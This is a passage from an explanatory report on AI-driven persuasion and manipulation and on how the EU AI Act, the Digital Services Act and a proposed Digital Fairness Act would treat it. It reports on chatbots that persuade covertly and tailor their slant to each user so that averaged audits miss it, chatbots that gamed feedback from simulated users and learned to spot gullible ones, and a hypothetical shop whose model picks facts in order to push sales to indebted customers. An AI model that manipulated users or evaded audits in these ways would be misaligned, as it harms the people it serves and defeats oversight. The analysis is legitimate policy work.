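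Even with the restrained version, the covert group rated their chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was only about 0.12 standard deviations, and the covert group used their chatbot just as much during the study. A company might accept these drawbacks, particularly if its users had no alternative.

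The best test of whether hiding a chatbot's goal matters would keep the conversation the same and vary only whether people knew the goal. None of these studies did that for political opinions, and none combined a hidden goal with a reward model that learned over weeks which remarks worked on a particular user. Velez and colleagues only gave their chatbot instructions, and they note that training for persuasion or slanted sources might persuade more effectively. Their participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might encounter persuasive material. A stronger covert campaign could therefore do better than theirs, although it would still need opportunities to persuade people.

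Velez and colleagues expect that outside auditors could catch such campaigns, since covert persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. An auditor could send the same questions repeatedly and look for a new political slant. That should work if every user gets the same slant, but in this experiment the chatbot argued for basic income with its opponents and against it with its supporters. Much of the slant would have cancelled out in an average over all users, so an auditor would have had to compare the replies given to people with different views.

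## The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

The first bans in the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 February 2025. Among them, Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in significantly harmful ways, and Article 5(1)(b) bans those that exploit certain vulnerabilities with similar results. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

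Both bans clearly cover cases such as a chatbot that impersonates a relative to steal money. It is less clear whether they cover a system that steers people by choosing which true things to show them.

### The conditions

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
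3. The techniques have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) replaces the second condition with a requirement that the system exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but a regulator doesn't have to show that the system impaired the person's ability to decide.

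The European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets these conditions in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines.

### How the Commission reads them

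The Act does not define the three techniques. The Commission describes subliminal techniques as those that influence people without their being aware of the influence, how it works or how it affects their decisions. The classic example is an image shown too briefly to notice, but the Commission also lists misdirection, which draws attention to some content so that people miss other content. Manipulative techniques are designed to influence people's behaviour in ways that undermine their autonomy, typically by exploiting biases or weaknesses. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

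Despite the word "purposefully", the Commission does not think that anybody has to intend the manipulation. Intent to distort behaviour is sufficient but not necessary, because the text also covers techniques that merely have that effect. A system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or by gaming human feedback during reinforcement learning. The second closely matches what happened to the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings. However, the Commission makes an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided that the company has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely.

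Material distortion means more than a minor influence. The Commission borrows from EU consumer law, under which a regulator need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision. If the manipulation is too personalised to judge by its effect on an average person, authorities may consider its effect on specific individuals instead. To make an informed decision, a person must understand the options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour, which hardly anyone who uses a recommender could explain.

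Harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its significance depends on how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. For example, the Commission says that a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking falls outside the ban, because the discomfort is temporary and the health benefit outweighs it.

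The ban does not cover lawful persuasion, which the Commission describes as open about its aims and based on accurate information that people can evaluate. Personalised recommendations qualify if they rest on transparent algorithms and on users' preferences and controls. A system does not qualify if it secretly infers shoppers' emotions and then offers them expensive products when they are most likely to buy. Advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it. Complying with other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, also counts in a company's favour.

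Transparency is a weak dividing line if the aim is to limit influence. In the e-book experiment, labelling sponsored books did not significantly reduce the chatbot's effect. Transparency is easier to defend as a way to let people judge an influence for themselves, provided they understand what they are told.

### A shop that shows only true facts

Suppose an online electronics shop sells on credit and has 40 accurate facts about each product, such as test results, customer ratings, repair rates and running costs. The page always shows the price, the credit terms and everything else the law requires. A model fills the remaining space with the five facts it predicts will make that particular customer most likely to buy. There are 658,008 ways to choose five facts from 40, and none contains a false statement. A link leads to the full list, but few people open it.

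| Condition | Does the shop meet it? | Evidence a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|
| AI system in use | Yes | Technical documentation |
| Manipulative or deceptive technique | Doubtful | The training objective and records of which facts the model left out |
| Decisions that people would not otherwise have taken | Probably | Purchase rates with chosen, random and complete facts |
| Impaired ability to decide | Doubtful | Tests of what customers in each group understood |
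| Significant harm | Not for most customers | Debts and other losses, with evidence linking them to the selection |

The strongest argument that the technique is deceptive comes from consumer law. The Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts the consumer's decision. If the model regularly leaves out a product's poor repair record when customers care about reliability, they may wrongly conclude that the product rarely breaks. The earlier example of the feed with five favourable reports out of ten works the same way. The shop could reply that every seller chooses which selling points to mention, and that a reasonably observant customer knows this.

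A model rewarded for sales could serve that objective by telling a parent with a sleeping baby how quiet a vacuum cleaner is, which is helpful, or by hiding the vacuum's repair record from another customer. The training objective would not show which of these the model had done, so the regulator would need the shop's records of individual selections, including the facts that each customer did not see.

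To test the effect on decisions, the shop could randomly show customers the chosen five facts, a random five or all 40. If the chosen facts increase sales and the customers who saw them understand the product as well as the other groups do, the model may have found the facts that matter to them. If those customers buy more but know less about the drawbacks, that is evidence of impairment. The Act doesn't specify which group to use as the baseline, which matters because the chosen facts might leave people better informed than random ones but worse informed than the full list.

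The harm condition would probably protect the shop even if the regulator proved everything else. Suppose a million people visit, and the selection raises the share who buy on credit from 4% to 5%, adding 10,000 purchases. If each leaves the buyer €60 worse off, customers lose €600,000 in total. But the Commission says the effects on individuals must be significant in each case, so small losses can't be added together to meet the condition. The result could be different if 100 of those customers fell into serious debt and the shop could have foreseen it.

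### Customers in debt

Now suppose the model learns that customers already in debt respond best to the fact that they have nothing to pay for three months. This case is closer to Article 5(1)(b). One of the Commission's examples is an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes who are in dire financial trouble.

The shop never gave its model data on who was in debt, though, and the model relied on clues such as late-night visits and abandoned baskets. The Commission accepts that targeting can work through proxies that closely track a protected characteristic, but excludes broad variables such as the make of someone's phone. It also says that a system that disadvantages poorer people because its training data is biased does not automatically exploit them. The company becomes responsible if it knows that its system unlawfully discriminates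 against them and that significant harm is likely, but does not correct it.

A regulator would need to compare what indebted customers saw with what others saw. That requires knowing who was in debt, which the shop may never have recorded. A company that avoids collecting this information may be harder to catch than one that checks whether its model treats vulnerable customers badly.

Article 5(1)(b) also leaves out many vulnerabilities that a selector could exploit. The Commission excludes loneliness, for example, because anybody may experience it. The European Parliament's 2023 draft covered "known or predicted personality traits", but the final text does not. The provision would therefore not protect people merely for being gullible, as were the users whom Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to recognise. Article 5(1)(a) could still apply, and encouraging someone to take heroin would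 clearly meet its harm condition.

### Undefined terms and slow harm

Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, criticised the draft for leaving its central terms undefined. They suggested identifying manipulative techniques by incentives, intent and covertness, three of the four axes that Carroll and colleagues use. The Commission has since addressed part of this criticism in its guidelines, but it explains manipulation largely as influence that undermines autonomy, which is no easier to measure.

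Franklin and colleagues also wanted the ban to cover changes in preferences. A system could change what someone wants today and affect their behaviour only much later, when the connection would be hard to trace. The final text still refers to behaviour. The Commission counts interference with how people form opinions and beliefs, and accepts that harm may take time to appear, but a regulator must still connect the influence to a harmful decision. The ban would therefore be difficult to enforce against a recommender that gradually changed its users' tastes. Adding preferences to the ban would close this gap, but courts would then have to decide how users' preferences should have developed.

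Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, worries about chatbots that reinforce a person's low mood over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook acknowledges that the Act covers harm that accumulates, but doubts it will prevent this kind. Telling people they are talking to a machine may not help, because they can become attached to it anyway, and Krook cites evidence that telling them can even deepen their trust.

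The Commission's reading covers much of what Krook describes. The Commission says that psychological harm can build up unnoticed, and gives the example of a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and potentially suicidal. The greater difficulty is proving that a system caused the harm. A company is not responsible for outside causes that it could neither control nor reasonably foresee, and a person's depression usually has several causes. Investigators can sometimes establish a connection. Krook cites a British coroner's finding that recommendations on Instagram and Pinterest contributed to a teenager's death, but that finding came only after the harm had occurred.

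The harm threshold has a good justification, because without it fines of up to 7% of turnover could apply to trivial sales tricks. But the threshold also excludes influence that matters mainly when added up across many people. X's algorithm, for example, made some users' political attitudes more conservative without obviously harming them physically, psychologically or financially. The Commission mentions broader harm to society, but mostly when it accompanies harm to individuals.

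The exception for incidental manipulation gives companies a useful reason to test their systems, but standard tests can miss the behaviour. Williams and colleagues' most selective chatbot did no worse on such tests than the original. If a company ran them in good faith and missed the manipulation, whether its precautions were "appropriate" would depend on whether it should have known to look for harm that only certain users trigger.

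### Enforcement and the 2026 amendment

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 5, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to them. If a case crosses borders, the authority must inform the Commission and its counterparts in other member states. The Commission can then decide whether the practice falls under a ban.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had separate powers over general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million. In October, Euronews reported that the first test of the rules concerned incidents at AI labs (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

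An amendment that took effect on 2 December 2026 bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It covers systems built for this purpose and, as Jarovsky explains, systems without adequate safeguards if such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

That wording avoids the question of what the designer intended, and a regulator can check compliance by trying to produce the images. A similar rule for manipulation would be harder to check, because the regulator would have to reproduce a change in a person, which might depend on months of earlier exposure.

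### Rules without the harm threshold

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, bans platform interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, even if they cause no significant harm. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems. The largest platforms must also offer a version that does not use profiling, and must assess and reduce the risks their systems, including recommenders, pose to society. These duties apply even to feeds whose effects on any one person are too small to fall under the AI Act's ban.

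However, they would not help much with the electronics shop. A shop that sells only its own goods is not an online platform, and Article 25 does not apply to practices covered by the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. That directive is more promising because it prohibits misleading commercial practices whether or not they cause significant harm.

On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed replacing that directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 would ban every trader with an online interface from designing or operating it in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The shop's selection of facts could well fall under this wording, even if no customer lost much money. A regulator would still have to distinguish manipulation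 from a good choice of selling points.

In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome two clarifications. People could count as vulnerable because of their personal circumstances, not just because they belong to a category such as the elderly. Continuing to use a service would also count as a commercial decision, which matters for feeds because they are often optimised to increase use.

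The proposal is weaker on personalised advertising. It would ban profiling-based advertising that uses sensitive data or targets a consumer the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be a minor. In its impact assessment, the Commission had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but according to the blog, the relevant article does not include it. That ban would have most directly addressed a shop whose model finds customers in debt.

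Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The Commission estimates that the proposal's measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer losses a year, including the value of lost time. As of mid-November, neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, had taken a position. If they adopt the proposal as written, it will apply 12 months after it enters into force.
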